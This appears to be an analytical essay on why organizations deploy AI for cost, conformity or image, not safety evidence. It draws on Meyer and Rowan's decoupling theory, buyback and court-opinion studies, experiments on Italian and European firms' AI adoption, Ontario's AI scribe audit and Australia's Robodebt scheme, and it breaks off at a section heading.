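# AI deployments driven by organizational motives rather than safety evidence

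## How institutional theory explains the gap between safety rules and decisions

Organizations adopt artificial intelligence (AI) systems partly for organizational motives, such as saving money, controlling staff or clients, keeping a release date, or looking modern. Most organizations that deploy AI also run a safety process, consisting of the reviews, audits, sign-offs and policies they say they apply before and after deployment. The process is meant to bring safety evidence (test results, legal advice, expert warnings, data from use) to the people who decide. Sometimes it does, but in other cases everyone completes their part and the decision is the same as it would have been without the process. Sociologists described this pattern in schools, hospitals and companies decades before AI reached them, in work known as institutional theory.

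A recent procurement in the Canadian province of Ontario is a small example of this pattern. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, drew up a list of approved vendors of "AI scribes", programs that record a conversation between doctor and patient and write the medical note. On May 12, 2026, the province's auditor general, Shelley Spence, published an audit that covered the list, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, 2026). Spence found that the accuracy of the notes counted for 4 percent of a bidder's points and a business presence in Ontario for 30 percent. Supply Ontario did evaluate accuracy, but a bidder could have scored zero on accuracy, bias controls and system security and still have made the list. Spence's office also reviewed tests in which software from all 20 approved vendors transcribed two simulated consultations.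 Every product made errors or left things out in at least one of them, and nine invented information about the patient, according to the news report *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*.

### Why organizations keep their rules apart from their work

The founding text on such arrangements, Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), starts from a puzzle about formal structure, meaning an organization's offices, departments, positions and programs, and the stated goals and policies that tie these together. The standard explanation was that organizations have formal structure because complex work needs coordination. Field researchers, however, kept finding that staff broke the rules, managers left decisions unimplemented, and inspection was too vague to coordinate anything. If formal structure does not steer the work, something else must explain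 why organizations have so much of it.

Meyer and Rowan's answer is legitimacy, the belief of outsiders such as regulators, investors and the public that an organization acts properly. People widely agree that a responsible organization has certain parts, such as a personnel department, an accounting system and a safety program. Meyer and Rowan call these shared ideas myths, meaning that people take them for granted without checking whether they work, not that they are false. An organization that builds the expected parts gains trust, money and protection from blame, and one that leaves them out looks negligent. In their safety example, a No Smoking sign protects a building's owner from a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it. Economic forecasts can protect managers in a similar way even if nobody reads them, since managers whose plans have failed can point to the forecasts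 to show that they followed a prudent procedure.

They apply the same reasoning to technology, writing that accepted techniques "establish an organization as appropriate, rational, and modern" whether or not they improve efficiency. This can explain both the purchase of an AI system and the review that accompanies it. A hospital may buy the system because modern hospitals have one, and review it because responsible hospitals conduct reviews.

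Meyer and Rowan argue that rules that please outsiders can conflict with an organization's work. The rules are general, so a standard treatment may make little sense for a particular patient. Money spent on the expected structures adds cost without helping to get the work done. The rules also contradict each other because they come from different sources. Meyer and Rowan consider four responses and find each inadequate. An organization that defies the rules loses support, and one that follows them rigidly fails at its work. If it admits that its structure and its work do not match, it destroys the credibility the structure was meant to win. If it promises reform, it concedes that its present arrangements are not valid.

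The fifth arrangement, called decoupling, is the one that lasts. The organization keeps the structure for the outside world but lets the work follow practical needs. The gap between the two survives only if nobody looks at it closely, because close inspection "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". So managers delegate to professionals and do not check them. They state goals as activities, such as treating patients rather than curing them, and data on results drop out of sight. Inspections still take place, but only as ceremony. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments cooperate by accepting credentials and vague goals at face value, partly because that makes for a steadier relationship than control would. The result can be called ceremonial compliance, in which people perform the visible steps of a rule in a way that cannot change the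 decision.

Meyer and Rowan's original article makes two qualifications that are often overlooked. First, people inside a decoupled organization mostly act in good faith and work hard to make things come out right, rather than committing fraud. The article takes no position on whether such organizations serve society well or badly overall. Second, organizations lie on a continuum. At one end, customers can easily judge the output, as with a routine manufactured product, so organizations survive by being efficient and have little room for ceremony. Decoupling belongs to the other end, where output is hard to judge. Many AI systems are at that end because their errors can be hard to detect. A mistake in a medical note, for example, may be found months later or never.

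### How the same structures spread, and how they come to count as proof

If organizations gain legitimacy by having what others have, they should grow alike. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, call this isomorphism and distinguish three routes to it. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, Powell used to see colorfully dressed students dash into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes, and this was one of the observations that prompted their work.

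Coercive isomorphism results from pressure by those with power over an organization, as when a hospital appoints a privacy officer because the law requires one. Mimetic isomorphism is imitation under uncertainty. For example, a hospital that cannot tell whether an AI scribe will save time buys one because another hospital in town did. Normative isomorphism spreads through the professions, as when managers who took the same courses bring the same risk checklist to every employer. An organization can adopt a practice in any of these three ways without evidence that it works.

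Copying also makes it likely that an organization will carry out a rule faithfully and get nothing from it. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy does not achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell think the second kind is now more common and more consequential, because outside pressure for accountability makes it harder to leave a policy on paper. They expect it where the link between means and ends is unclear, and they say it makes internal structures more complex, keeps the organization constantly reforming itself, and diverts resources from its core goals.

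Ontario has an example of each gap. Policy and practice diverged in staff use of AI. The government approved certain AI tools, but staff used them at a rate of about 6 percent, compared with 94 percent for generative AI websites it had not approved, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), which cites the same audit. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario reported that the responsible ministry had left many unsafe sites unblocked on government devices. The scribe scoring shows a gap between means and ends, since evaluators could follow the scoring scheme exactly and still let inaccurate software through. An inspector who checks only whether staff followed the procedure will catch the first gap but miss the second.

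Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar at Berkeley, argued that courts and regulators often accept ceremonial compliance. In the process Edelman called legal endogeneity, organizations respond to a vague law by building compliance structures of their own design, and judges and regulators gradually come to accept those structures as proof of compliance. The organizations a law regulates thus help determine what it means. Harassment complaints in American workplaces are the clearest example. *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's review of Edelman's book on the subject, describes how employers' lawyers cited internal grievance procedures as a defense. Judges at first mentioned the procedures occasionally, later treated them as relevant, and in two 1998 decisions the Supreme Court accepted them as a defense in hostile work environment cases. After that, in Dobbin's account, a judge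 could disregard evidence of widespread harassment, find a grievance procedure and "check the box".

The quantitative evidence for the theory comes from a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of a policy or procedure that an employer had not discriminated. Judges deferred most when the plaintiff had little power and when the legal question depended on something that can't be observed directly, such as the employer's intent. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on a policy or procedure without examining whether it worked. The effect was larger in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tend to favor plaintiffs.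 None of the federal equal employment statutes required such policies or procedures. These are correlations in written opinions, and employers with good procedures may also have had better cases. Still, the conditions Edelman singles out (vague law, no clear measure of outcomes, and a layer of lawyers and consultants in between) also apply to much of AI regulation.

### A test on share buybacks

Decoupling, the separation of rules from practice, is hard to observe because organizations seldom disclose it. Share buybacks are an exception. When a board adopts a buyback program, it announces how many of the company's own shares managers may purchase, and later purchases are on record, so a researcher can calculate the fraction actually bought. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, did this for 412 large and medium-sized American companies from 1985 to 1991. Investors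 were then pressing companies to prove that managers served shareholders. They welcomed buybacks, which return to shareholders spare cash that managers might otherwise spend on expansion or perks, and share prices rose on average when programs were announced. The companies adopted 544 programs between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the five years before. But a program sets no date for purchases, so managers can announce one and buy few or no shares.

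Westphal and Zajac measured implementation as the shares a company bought in a year divided by the shares it could have bought under the program that year. The average was 0.09. A company that bought at that rate for five years would have bought around 40 percent of what it had announced. This is consistent with the average shortfall on earlier programs in their data, which was 57 percent.

To find out which companies decoupled, they built an index of the chief executive's power over the board from four things: how long the executive had served compared with the directors, what share of the directors had joined after the executive, whether the executive chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. They also recorded whether a company shared directors with companies that had not fulfilled their own programs. A first statistical model estimated which companies adopt a program,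 so that peculiarities of the adopters would not distort the second model, which estimated how much they bought in each of the following five years. The second model controlled for cash flow, debt, size, stock returns and other financial conditions.

Companies bought back less stock when the chief executive had more power over the board. They also bought back less when their directors sat on the boards of companies that had not followed through, and when they had earlier adopted an incentive plan for executives without granting the promised shares. The last two effects were stronger under a powerful chief executive. A company's record of unfulfilled buybacks predicted little by itself. Large investors did not help as monitors, since companies with more institutional shareholders bought back, if anything, less.

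The effects are real but small. In the main model, a one-standard-deviation increase in a chief executive's power is associated with a yearly purchase rate about 0.4 percentage points lower, against an average of 9. Companies whose directly connected peers had bought nothing bought about 2 points a year less than those whose peers had completed their programs. Westphal and Zajac thus show that the gap was wide and that the interests of powerful people explain some of it. They concede that a price war, a lawsuit or an unexpected research project can stop a purchase, but argue that such events are random and cannot produce a pattern across hundreds of companies. This argument is weaker against strategic delay, because a program without a set date also gives a company the option to buy when its shares look cheap, and one that bought little may simply have waited. The finance professor David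 Ikenberry, whose research is the subject of *Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009), agreed that some companies announce programs they never mean to carry out, but he found such cases rare and thought most programs had sound economic motives.

*Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, an earlier paper by Westphal and Zajac (1998), helps explain why a company would adopt a program it never carries out. Westphal and Zajac followed more than 400 corporations over ten years and found that the stock market could reward companies for adopting executive incentive plans even when they never put the plans into effect. Adoption also headed off other reforms that would have limited the chief executive's control. This second result is more troubling for safety rules, because an announced safeguard that does nothing may still take the place of one that would have worked.

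### Objections, and what they leave standing

A common complaint about the theory is that it fits everything, since decoupling covers both an organization that ignores its policy and one that follows it without any improvement. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) make a version of this criticism in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, under the heading "Anything goes?". On their view, a policy left on paper is a problem of legitimacy, meaning what outsiders believe, and better monitoring exposes it, while a policy that fails to work is a technical problem that calls for a better design. They argue that using one word for both blurs the difference. The criticism is fair, and the remedy is to keep the two apart in every case and to say beforehand what would count against the diagnosis. The buyback study shows that this is possible, since its measure could have come out near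 one.

A gap between rules and decisions is also weak evidence of motive. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, interviewed 359 people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where firms left the response to local units, some gaps were intentional and others had emerged unintentionally.

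Other critics doubt that decoupling lasts. A company's critics can hold it to a public promise, and its own staff may come to believe in it. Researchers call the promise "aspirational talk" and the later closing of the gap "recoupling." Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for the social and environmental effects of large projects that banks finance. From interviews and public documents they reconstructed two rival stories, one in which the standard's rapid spread was a success and another in which the standard was irrelevant to what banks did. Over time a third story displaced both, in which banks were gradually and unavoidably becoming committed. Haack and colleagues call their evidence that hypocrisy is a passing phase tentative. The evidence is limited because they traced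 how people talked about the standard and did not measure what happened on the projects.

Even so, the objection changes how one should read a case. A policy that had no force in one year may have some three years later, so a decision should be compared with the policy as it stood at the time. Some structures are also more than symbolic. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which hiring goals and timetables, for which employers were accountable, brought more women and minorities into management, while diversity training and networking programs did little. Recoupling cannot undo the harm a system caused before the organization acted on its promise.

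The last objection is that there is nothing wrong with saving money. Public agencies have limited budgets, and a cheaper process can free staff for people who need them. Ontario's doctors had long asked for help with paperwork, the Canadian broadcaster CJME reported, and an AI scribe that saves them an hour a day may do patients good even if some notes contain errors. An organizational motive is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing. An agency that looks at an error rate, judges the benefit worth it, and deploys has used its safety evidence, whether or not its judgment was sound. The theory applies only where the evidence could not have affected the outcome.

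### Four questions to ask of a deployment

These objections suggest a test that a given deployment can pass as well as fail. It consists of four questions.

1. What did the organization want from the system? Budget papers, contracts, internal messages and scoring schemes are better sources here than press releases.
2. Which safety process did it run, and when? A review that begins after the contract is signed has less to decide.
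3. What evidence did it have at the time? Later findings do not count, unless someone could have obtained them earlier at reasonable cost.
4. Would different evidence have changed the decision?

The fourth question matters most and is the hardest to answer, because it concerns something that did not happen. It helps to know whether the process included a failing grade, whether anyone had the authority to stop the deployment, and whether the organization had ever stopped or changed a system because of a bad result. A single halted project is strong evidence that a process affects decisions, while a long run of approvals is weaker evidence that it does not, because the systems may all have been good.

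The questions are fairly easy to answer for Ontario. The province wanted relief for doctors and, judging by the scoring weights, business for firms with a presence in the province. It chose vendors through a points-based evaluation, relying on test transcripts for some matters and the vendors' own claims for others. *If AI scribes were the test run*, a Healthy Debate article by physicians who use scribes themselves, treats that reliance on unverified claims as a more important finding than the invented notes. The scoring scheme settles the fourth question for accuracy, because a vendor could have scored zero on accuracy and still passed.

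When the answer to the fourth question is no, the next question is what happened to the evidence, because the remedies differ. Decision-makers may have overridden it, meaning that a warning or a bad result reached them before the decision and they went ahead without addressing it. An override can be identified by a dated document and a recipient. In other cases nobody gathered the evidence, although a test was feasible and the risk was foreseeable. One would expect this from Meyer and Rowan's account of avoided inspection, and it leaves the fewest records because there is no suppressed report to find. Or people may have examined the evidence and misread it in good faith, drawing a conclusion that was defensible given what they knew. Observers who already know about the harm tend to mistake a misreading for an override, so whoever alleges an override should have to prove it.

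A single deployment can involve both overriding safety evidence and failing to gather it. If Ontario's evaluators had the faulty transcripts when they scored accuracy, as the existence of an accuracy score implies, the scoring scheme overrode that evidence by making accuracy worth 4 points out of 100. On security, Supply Ontario relied on the vendors' statements instead of gathering evidence.

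## Italian firms told what their competitors had adopted

Outsiders can't easily tell why a firm adopted an AI system, because a firm that copied its rivals can always say it wanted efficiency. Researchers can test whether competitors influence a firm's plans by telling a random half of firms how many competitors use a technology. If those firms then plan to use more of it than the others do, the information very probably caused the difference. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms.

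The study was part of the Bank of Italy's annual survey of industrial and service firms with at least 20 employees, which firms answered between February and May 2025. About 27 percent of the firms used AI that year, mostly as an experiment or in a limited way. About 23 percent used robots, and most of those used them extensively.

### What the firms believed and what they learned

Each firm first guessed what share of similar companies, "potentially your competitors", were using robotics, AI or both. The researchers then told half the firms the share for their sector and size, calculated from the previous year's survey. Metal and engineering firms with 50 or more employees, for example, were told that 59 percent of their competitors were adopters, and trading firms with fewer than 50 were told 17 percent. Afterwards, all the firms estimated the share for 2027 and said whether they intended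 to use each of three technologies by then: predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies; generative AI, which produces text or images; and robots.

Among the firms that received no figure, the average guess was about 13 percent, which was 24.6 percentage points too low. Of these firms, 93 percent guessed at least 2.5 points too low. Their average forecast for 2027 was 19 percent, still well below the share the survey had recorded for 2024. Cullen and colleagues measured these errors only in the uninformed half because most respondents filled in the form on their own and could go back and correct their guesses after seeing the answer, as some evidently did.

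The size of the error depends on how adopters are counted. In a European Union survey that Cullen and colleagues cite, 8.2 percent of Italian firms used AI in 2025, less than a third of the Bank of Italy's figure. The EU survey includes smaller firms and uses different questions. Some of the apparent ignorance may therefore be disagreement about what counts as using AI.

Firms believed the figure they received, up to a point. The researchers modeled a firm's new estimate as a weighted average:

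new estimate = α × figure received + (1 − α) × own guess

Firms gave the new information about a quarter of the weight (α was estimated at 0.26) and their own earlier guess the rest. The information still raised their average forecast of competitors' adoption in 2027 from 19.3 to 27.4 percent.

### Plans changed for robots, but not detectably for AI

| Technology | Uninformed firms planning to use it by 2027 | Effect of the information | p-value |
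|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 37.6% | +6.7 points | 0.029 |
| Predictive AI | 48.1% | +2.1 points | 0.515 |
| Generative AI | 52.2% | −0.2 points | 0.955 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the information had no effect. One result at 0.029 among three outcomes would be weak evidence by itself, but the robot result is stronger because firms that had misjudged their competitors' adoption by more also responded more. Each extra percentage point of expected adoption by competitors raised a firm's own probability of planning to use robots by an estimated 0.704 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.2. The same estimates for predictive and generative AI were 0.02 and 0.07, with slightly larger standard errors.

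Firms could still be responding to their rivals' use of AI. The 90 percent confidence intervals allow for increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 for generative AI, about the size of the effect on robots. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be weaker for AI because more firms already planned to use it, which left less room for an increase, and because firms have less reason to hurry when competitors are only trying out a new technology. The wording of the message may also have mattered, since it gave one combined figure for both technologies. A metalworking firm told that 59 percent of its competitors use robots or AI may well think of robots.

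A follow-up experiment in the last quarter of 2025 asked about AI alone. In *Innovation without borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues ran it with 3,316 firms in 12 countries, as part of a survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. Interviewers told half the firms what share of similar firms had invested in AI by June 2025, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy combined. On average, firms had underestimated the share by 14 percentage points for their own country and by 7 for the three large ones. The informed firms planned to put 10.13 percent of the next year's investment into AI, compared with 8.33 percent for the others (p < 0.001).

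Firms seem to have responded only to information about domestic competitors. A one-point increase in the share of domestic competitors that a firm expected to invest raised the AI share of its own investment by 0.57 points. The estimated effect for foreign competitors was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark* predicts that the effect found for robots will reach AI as the technology matures. But the two experiments are compatible even without that change, because they measured different things. The Italian firms said whether they would use AI, while the European firms said how much of their investment would go to it. Baumann and colleagues also found no significant effect on whether a firm would invest in AI at all, and 78 percent of their uninformed firms already planned to invest something. News about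 rivals may do more to increase AI budgets than to persuade firms to start investing in AI.

Both experiments recorded plans, which companies do not always carry out, as the record of announced share buybacks shows. The trial registration for the European experiment, *Innovation Across Borders*, mentions a follow-up survey and a link to balance sheets only as possibilities.

### Why a firm might follow its rivals

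Institutional theory has a ready explanation for these results, which is that firms under uncertainty copy each other to look legitimate (mimetic isomorphism). Economists have two others. A firm may fear losing sales to better-equipped rivals, or it may infer from their purchases that the technology works. Baumann and colleagues build a model from the two economic explanations. Reduced to a single country, it gives a firm's level of adoption, k, as

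k = (1 − λ) × E[ω] + λ × E[K]

Here E[ω] is the return the firm expects from the technology itself, E[K] is the adoption it expects from other firms, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that others' adoption has in its own returns. News that rivals have invested raises E[K] (the competitive effect). It also raises E[ω], because the rivals presumably had a reason to invest (the learning effect). The model has no separate term for legitimacy. A firm that expects investors to think less of it for lacking AI has a higher λ, as does a firm that fears losing customers, and the two firms' survey answers would look the same.

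Random assignment rules out one other explanation, that a common cause such as a subsidy or a labor shortage leads many firms to adopt at once. Among the uninformed Italian firms, those that expected competitors to adopt more also planned to adopt more themselves, for all three technologies. The experiment confirmed a causal effect only for robots, so a study based on the correlations alone would have reported peer pressure to adopt AI that the experiment did not detect.

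To separate the effect of competition from that of learning, both teams compared different types of firms, reasoning that a firm with few competitors has less to fear from them. The comparisons point in opposite directions. In Italy the response was somewhat stronger in markets where a few firms hold most of the sales (0.73, against 0.57 elsewhere) and among firms that charge high markups over cost (0.70 against 0.49). None of the differences was statistically significant. Cullen and colleagues conclude that learning must play some part. UCLA Anderson Review's *What Sparks Tech Adoption?* presents the strong response of high-markup firms as a sign that they feared falling behind, which is hard to reconcile with its remark that such firms face limited direct competition.

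In the European data, the response was stronger in less concentrated markets (0.80 against 0.42) and among smaller firms (0.84 against 0.43), as expected if competition drives it. But the two larger estimates are unreliable, because the information changed beliefs too little in those groups to calculate them precisely. The gap between domestic and foreign news does not distinguish between the three explanations, since all of them predict it. Domestic firms are closer rivals, they work under more similar conditions, and the same customers, banks and regulators judge them.

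The Italian estimates are weak evidence against copying for its own sake. If firms imitate most when they are uncertain, they should have followed their rivals more closely on AI than on robots, which Italian industry has used for decades, but the estimates show the opposite. A proper test of whether firms seek legitimacy would vary who sees their plans, for example by telling some firms that the researchers would publish their plans by name, but neither experiment did this.

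Learning is the most favorable of the three explanations, but even if firms were learning from their rivals' adoption, they would learn little about safety. A rival's purchase is some evidence that the technology is profitable for the buyer. It is much weaker evidence about harm to patients, job applicants or clients, which may never affect the buyer's finances. The message to firms contained no error rates or record of problems. Both papers treat the low guesses as a possible cause of underinvestment and suggest that governments publicize how widely firms have adopted the technology. Such a campaign could speed up deployment without giving anyone new safety evidence.

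### What adopters say they want

The European questionnaire also gave firms that used AI a fixed list of reasons for using it and asked for their two main ones. Improving core processes came first with 28 percent, followed by non-core processes (25 percent), research and innovation (14 percent), lower personnel costs (12 percent) and a wider range of products (9 percent). Keeping up with competitors is not among the reasons Baumann and colleagues report, but their experiment shows that news about competitors changes planned budgets, so stated motives are an incomplete guide even when people answer honestly.

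The same caution applies to *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed people who build AI agents. These agents are programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. The survey collected 306 responses between July and October 2025 and focused on 86 systems that were in production or on trial with real users. Sixty-six respondents gave reasons for building an agent, and they could choose more than one. Of these, 80 percent chose higher productivity, 72 percent chose fewer hours of human work, and only 12 percent chose risk mitigation.

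The last figure counts builders who wanted the agent to reduce some risk in the organization's work. It doesn't measure concern about risks from the agent itself, so it doesn't show how few builders care about safety. Pan and colleagues explain the low number by the difficulty of proving that an agent reduces risk. A team can time a task with and without the agent, but a reduction in risk takes much longer to confirm.

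Other answers show considerable caution. In 68 percent of the deployed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74 percent depend mainly on human evaluation. Teams also told interviewers that they released agents to their own staff first, where mistakes would do less harm. But 75 percent of teams used no formal benchmarks, partly because few suitable ones exist, and relied on expert feedback or live comparisons between versions. Without such benchmarks, an organization can measure the hours it saves more easily than the risk of harm.

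These answers came from engineers and other practitioners, whom Pan and colleagues reached largely through events at Berkeley and professional networks. The executives who approved the spending may have had other reasons. The researchers also warn against treating their percentages as estimates for the whole industry.

### Claiming AI without having it

A firm that mainly wants to look modern can falsely claim to have an AI system, which is cheaper than buying one. This is known as AI washing, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission has cautioned listed companies against it. Cullen and colleagues point out that a firm may publicize its technology to impress customers and investors, but may also hide it to keep an advantage over rivals.

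Westphal and Zajac found that the stock market sometimes rewarded companies for adopting executive incentive plans that they never put into effect. Companies might gain in a similar way from empty claims about AI, which are harder to check than a buyback, but this work does not establish that investors reward such claims.

Many companies' claims to use AI will also be true only in a weak sense. At the end of 2025, 70 percent of the firms in the European survey used AI, but 32 percent of all firms used it very infrequently and only 9 percent made significant use of it. Even an infrequent user can accurately tell investors that it uses AI. The adoption figures that Italian firms received had the same weakness, because they counted competitors that were only experimenting with AI or expected to start by the end of 2024.

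## Robodebt: an Australian welfare system built to meet a savings target

Robodebt was the popular name for a program the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to reclaim welfare payments. The software compared two income figures, divided one by a number of fortnights, and raised a debt, all without machine learning. The case still applies to AI because the main failure was the decision to rely on the calculation, and officials could have made the same decision about a far more sophisticated model. It also offers better evidence of motive than any survey, because the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, obtained thousands of internal emails, drafts and legal opinions.

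The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran Robodebt and paid welfare benefits, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the law on who could receive them.

### How averaging created false debts

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what they earn each fortnight. DHS knew only what recipients had reported. The tax office knew what employers had paid them, but often only as a yearly total. According to Holmes's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), DHS compared the two and told people to explain any discrepancy online. If they did not reply, could not explain it, or agreed that the employer's total was right, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given. It then raised a debt for every fortnight in which the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid.

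Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and lives on benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. The year's pay is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. The person now appears to have concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. If a benefit of A$500 falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), the calculation is:

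false debt = 13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850

DHS could add a 10 percent penalty, in this case A$585.

Averaging gives the right answer when someone earns the same amount every fortnight and the employer reports the exact dates of work. But employers did not have to report dates more precise than the financial year. Professor Whiteford of the Australian National University also analyzed DSS data for the Royal Commission and found that almost no recipients with earnings earned a completely stable amount, according to ANU Reporter.

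DHS had seldom used averaging before, and when it did, the recipient had often agreed that the average matched their real income. Its staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for detailed pay records.

### From a savings target to cabinet approval

The idea came from the compliance branch of DHS, whose staff were under pressure to handle more cases and find savings. In June 2014 they proposed using averaging much more widely and cited a section of the Social Security Act as authority. According to a summary of Holmes's report published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, they had misunderstood the section, which allowed averaging only in specific circumstances.

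DSS objected to the proposal. In a November 2014 email quoted in The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, David Mason, an acting director there, called it "flawed" because the law required fortnightly assessment. The department's lawyers were more cautious, advising that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The legal magazine LSJ reported that there is no evidence DSS passed this advice to DHS at the time, but DSS repeatedly raised the need for new legislation in January and February 2015. DHS's own 2014 analysis found that just over 95 percent of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts its staff had worked out by hand. Some of those differences may have been small, but the analysis gave DHS no reason to treat an average as proof of a debt.

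Scott Morrison became social services minister in December 2014 and publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". In February 2015 DHS sent him a brief proposing to review 866,857 discrepancies, with estimated savings of A$1.2 billion. Officials had removed explicit references to averaging from the draft after DSS objected to the practice, but the brief included DSS's advice that the proposal would need new legislation. Morrison signed it on February 20, agreeing that the two departments would work on the necessary legal changes.

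By March 3 the legal warning had disappeared. The proposal prepared for cabinet contained no reference to legal risk and stated that no legislation was required. It also included a false assurance that "there would be no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". Yet DHS still planned 866,857 reviews and expected to save A$1.1 billion. Holmes inferred from these figures and the speed of the drafting that nobody closely involved could have believed averaging had been dropped. Cabinet's spending committee approved the proposal on March 25. In the May budget, the government expected the whole package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this program.

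A truthful proposal would have been hard to get through parliament, because making averaging lawful would have meant retrospectively changing the basis on which people had already received benefits. barnoldlaw reproduces Holmes's view that parliament and the public would certainly have resisted this.

### Fewer staff, more letters

DHS could not reach the savings target if its staff continued to check each file, so it designed the program to run online with as little human involvement as possible. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its staff had previously reviewed in a year. Recipients now had to disprove the debt, for periods going back about five years, although the DHS website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. DHS left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

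DHS had already piloted a manual version of the process on 1,000 recipients and then on another 1,600 in May and June 2015. About 60 percent did not respond, far more than the budget estimates had assumed. Since DHS averaged the income of people who did not respond, it could expect to use averaging in most cases. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, but according to a November 2015 email, Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible, had advised that it would not go to her. Holmes could not establish whether Campbell learned the results some other way.

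DHS went ahead with the system without properly evaluating its pilot or testing the online screens on users. Amsterdam, by contrast, later stopped a welfare fraud model after piloting it. By January 27, 2017, DHS had used income averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. By then, newspapers had reported many demonstrably wrong debts, and some people had first learned of their debts from a debt collector. Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer, reported problems to supervisors in 2016 and wrote to Campbell in January 2017. Holmes found that Campbell did not engage with Taylor's concerns.

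### The Ombudsman's report as a defense

In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began examining the program, including whether it was lawful. DSS officials met the Ombudsman's staff on January 16 and did not mention the 2014 legal advice. DSS then requested a new opinion from one of the lawyers who had written that advice. The lawyer now advised that DHS could use averaged income "as a last resort", but cited no statute or case. Holmes found that pressure from a colleague had influenced this opinion. When the Ombudsman's office asked for DSS's legal advice in February, DSS sent only the new opinion.

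But DHS had separately given the Ombudsman the brief that Morrison signed, which referred to new legislation. The office asked DSS again, and on March 1 DSS sent both opinions. It explained the contradiction by claiming that DHS had since changed the process to let recipients correct the income figures, but DHS had planned to allow this from the start. The lawyers' instructions from 2014 would have revealed that plan, but DSS withheld them, according to a sealed chapter of Holmes's report quoted in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

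The Ombudsman's office had the unfavorable advice before it published its report. Its staff had drafted a passage on legality, but the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, did not include it. Holmes criticized that decision in findings quoted by The Canberra Times. Glenn's April 2017 report listed many technical faults but concluded that the program's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". The office had given substantial weight to a letter from Finn Pratt, the head of DSS, who wrote that the program was operating lawfully. Pratt did not know about the 2014 advice and had not checked. The letter became an appendix to the report.

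For the next two years, ministers and officials answered journalists, academics, welfare groups and a Senate committee by citing the report as proof that the program was legal. The overseer had accepted the department's assurance, much as the judges in Edelman's research deferred to employers, and the department then cited the report as independent support. Holmes found that the report gave the program a "veneer of legitimacy" and "did more harm than good". The timing made this worse, because most of the people DHS targeted received their letters after early 2017. The Australian Government's response to Holmes cites 681,292 reviews under the version of the program that started then.

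The Ombudsman tried again to address legality in early 2019, in a section of a draft follow-up report. The new head of DHS, Renee Leon, wrote back that the legal position was "not uncertain", and the Ombudsman removed the section.

Lawyers continued to warn against averaging during these years, as the summary published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and Holmes's overview record:

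| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | A tribunal member ruled that averaging alone was too little evidence for a debt | DHS did not appeal and continued to use averaging |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised DSS in a draft that the practice was not permissible | DSS paid the firm but never had the draft finalized |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors advised that DHS had no statutory basis for averaging in a case before the Federal Court | DHS recalculated that person's debt as zero and sought the Solicitor-General's opinion |
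| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income alone could not establish a debt | Officials told the minister five weeks later, and the government stopped the practice in November |

The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so outsiders could not easily see that DHS was losing cases. DHS corrected the debts of people who won and kept averaging the income of everyone else.

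### What ministers and officials said

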